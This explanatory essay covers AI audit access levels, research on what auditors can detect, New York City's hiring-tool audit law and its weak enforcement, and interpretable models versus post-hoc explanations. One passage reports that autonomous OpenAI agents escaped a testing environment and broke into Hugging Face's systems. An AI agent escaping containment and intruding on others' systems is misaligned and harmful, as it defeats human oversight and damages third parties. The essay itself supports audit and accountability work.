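*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels by what the examiner can see and do.

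| Level | What the examiner gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit cases and see the outputs | Outcome tests and controlled changes to inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or activations | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including its learned numbers | Study of its internal calculations, and retraining to expose hidden abilities |
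| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source and judging how the developer handled it |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with white-box access could check, for example, whether a language model's activations encode a user's political views. If they don't, that is better evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to those views than a set of untailored replies would be.

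Companies have argued the opposite. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Newer evidence suggests that each side is right about some questions.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each of these resources helps an auditor. For a fairness audit, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained neural networks of various sizes as auditors. Each auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For reasonably large auditors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on predictions that run from 0 to 1. Access to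 the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

The result was very different in another experiment, where a simulated dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised this by about 0.19 on average, but the auditor still made many mistakes.

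These were tiny models with five inputs, and the auditors had learned from about a thousand similar models for which Goyal and colleagues already knew the right answers. A regulator would rarely have that advantage. Internal access also worked less well on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained auditors to detect one type of lie by large language models, those with full access and the most data scored an average of 0.99 on that type but only 0.67 on others.

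The experiment with the dishonest developer also shows that black-box tests are reliable only if the company gives the auditor the same system it uses on customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee depends on this condition. An auditor could check that the systems match by comparing the test answers with logs of real decisions, or by applying for loans like an ordinary customer.

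### What access costs, and who controls it

Companies resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data in the training set. A leaked model could also help criminals. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train copies of it.

Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors could send tests for the company to run on its own servers, so that the model never leaves them. They call this "de facto" white-box access, though making the connection both flexible and secure is still an unsolved problem. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards could follow those in financial auditing, which include confidentiality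 agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

Even investigators who work on a company's premises can face limits on what they examine and publish. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report.

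*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide how much access outsiders get to the most advanced systems, and often allow only queries. A credit regulator has stronger legal powers than an invited researcher, but would have to use them. For many questions about discrimination, it could start by requesting the lender's decision records and a way to submit test cases, then demand access to the model's internals if the results looked suspicious.

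### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried requiring outcome tests by law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor to test the software each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The law doesn't require anyone to explain an individual rejection.

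The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

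If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the audit counts how many in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits and had to use the metric they criticised.

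Few employers published the required documents at first. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit report means a violation or a tool outside the law's scope.

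By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but *Null Compliance* reports that nearly all the results it examined were above 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each report can contain dozens of ratios and one low result is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

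The data behind the ratios were often poor. Auditors may combine data from several employers and jobs, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Combining jobs can also hide discrimination. If a tool strongly favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs, the two biases may cancel out. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its audit provided no information about the tool.

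Missing information about applicants was the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter by assuming that everyone whose details were missing belonged to one group. If *s* of the *n* known members of that group advanced, and *x* people's details are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

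In the example with 40 women out of 100, suppose the employer didn't know the sex of another 20 applicants. If all 20 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. On the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

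Companies still made bold claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### What happened when someone checked the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations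 among the same companies.

The complaints system was no better. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report imaginary problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, another company that conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account largely matches DLA Piper's.

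The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including better complaint tracking and more technical help with reviews. But it refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could but rarely did. Either way, a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to complain.

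Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new data analysis division. The law firm's advice to companies includes listing their automated hiring tools. Its prediction about the department's priorities is not yet evidence that the hiring audits have improved.

The New York experience shows that publishing a test result is only the informing stage of accountability. Someone still has to check the result and act on it. The experience doesn't show that outcome tests are useless. A ratio based on complete data from one employer and one job would give an applicant or a regulator information that no number of individual explanations could.

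### When the evidence belongs to another company

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their hiring tools. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

European law creates a similar difficulty when it requires a deployer to explain a decision that depends on a provider's model. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, argues that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the evidence. Many companies log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold that shaped the result. The provider may also update the model, and if its behaviour changes,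 a lender without version records may be unable to establish which version refused an applicant.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes how the evidence is typically divided after an incident. The model's owner has its learned parameters, training data and development history. The deployer has the prompts, logs and records of what the system did. A regulator may have only the outputs unless the owner or deployer cooperates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise concludes that no single participant can see the whole system. Internal teams know most about the technology, but outside users may notice problems that never appeared in tests.

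Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because a vendor's model gave them a score of 58 and the bank's threshold is 60. The bank can prove that it applied the threshold but may not be able to explain the score. The vendor can investigate the score but didn't choose the threshold, so an auditor needs evidence from both. Diakopoulos (2026) makes the same point in *Auditing AI Behavior* about systems in which one company builds on another's model. A bank could avoid much of this problem by requiring the vendor, before buying the model, to agree to keep old versions, announce changes and cooperate with the bank's regulator. If the vendor refused, the bank would at least know that it might be unable to account for its decisions.

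If a bank can query a vendor's model, it may be able to calculate SHAP values for a score, but those values won't show who chose the training data or ignored a warning about it. Those people are named in development records, approvals and contracts.

### Could the lender use a readable model instead?

An interpretable model would make some of this evidence unnecessary. With the original points rule, an examiner can add up the refused applicant's points, get 20 and confirm that the lender applied its rule. The applicant could do the same and see that they lost 40 points for a supposedly missed payment.

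Rudin argues for simple models in high-stakes decisions partly because their errors are easier to catch. COMPAS uses so many factors that a typing error in one of them can affect a person's bail or parole without anyone noticing. A model with three rules has far fewer inputs that could be wrong. Rudin also argues that when many different models predict about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is easy to read. Companies may have little incentive to look for it, because a model simple enough to write on a card is hard to sell.

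Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easy to justify for credit decisions, because it doesn't assume that an interpretable model will be as accurate, and a lender that finds a large loss of accuracy can publish the figures.

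The main objection is that readable models are less accurate for some tasks and don't exist for others. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, but a few rules can't read an X-ray or summarise a letter, where the raw inputs are pixels or words. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with much of Rudin's criticism but argues that large language models have removed the option of a readable model in many fields, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

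A bank doesn't have to let a language model make the decision. It could use the model to find the applicant's income and repayment history in documents, then apply a points rule to those facts. Leonelli proposes a more elaborate version, in which experts write down the relevant factors and the probabilities connecting them. The language model extracts values for those factors from the documents, and the experts' network computes the conclusion from them. An applicant could then challenge a particular factor or connection.

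Extraction is the weak point, and Leonelli concedes that it is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads an income of £45,000 as £4,500, the readable rule will work as written but use the wrong figure. Leonelli illustrates the design with a decision on benefits but doesn't test it on real cases. Even so, an applicant can compare an extracted income with a payslip, which is much easier than checking a Shapley value.

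A readable rule also leaves the other questions unanswered. The lender's points rule is about as simple as a credit model can be, but it approves 87.5% of one ethnic group and 65% of the other. The examiner has to count outcomes whichever model the lender uses.

### When explanations replace the evidence

If a regulator accepted SHAP charts as proof of fair treatment, that lender could submit thousands of them, each correctly showing zero for ethnicity. It would have a complete file and a formal claim to comply, but the gap between the groups, which the charts don't measure, would remain.

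Such a file can also make people trust a system too much. Leonelli argues that an explanation which varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it looks like transparency without providing it. This is a fair warning about people who can't test the explanation, but it goes too far for engineers and auditors who can. A regulator with a small staff may also spend time reading explanations that it could have spent counting decisions.

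Leonelli's last complaint is that post-hoc methods don't identify anyone who is responsible. The paper overstates the reason when it says that these explanations have no formal relationship to the model, since SHAP calculates its figures from the model's outputs. A regulator that wants to question whoever decided that income should be worth 40 points needs a record of that decision. If the regulator has never required lenders to keep one, the record may not exist.
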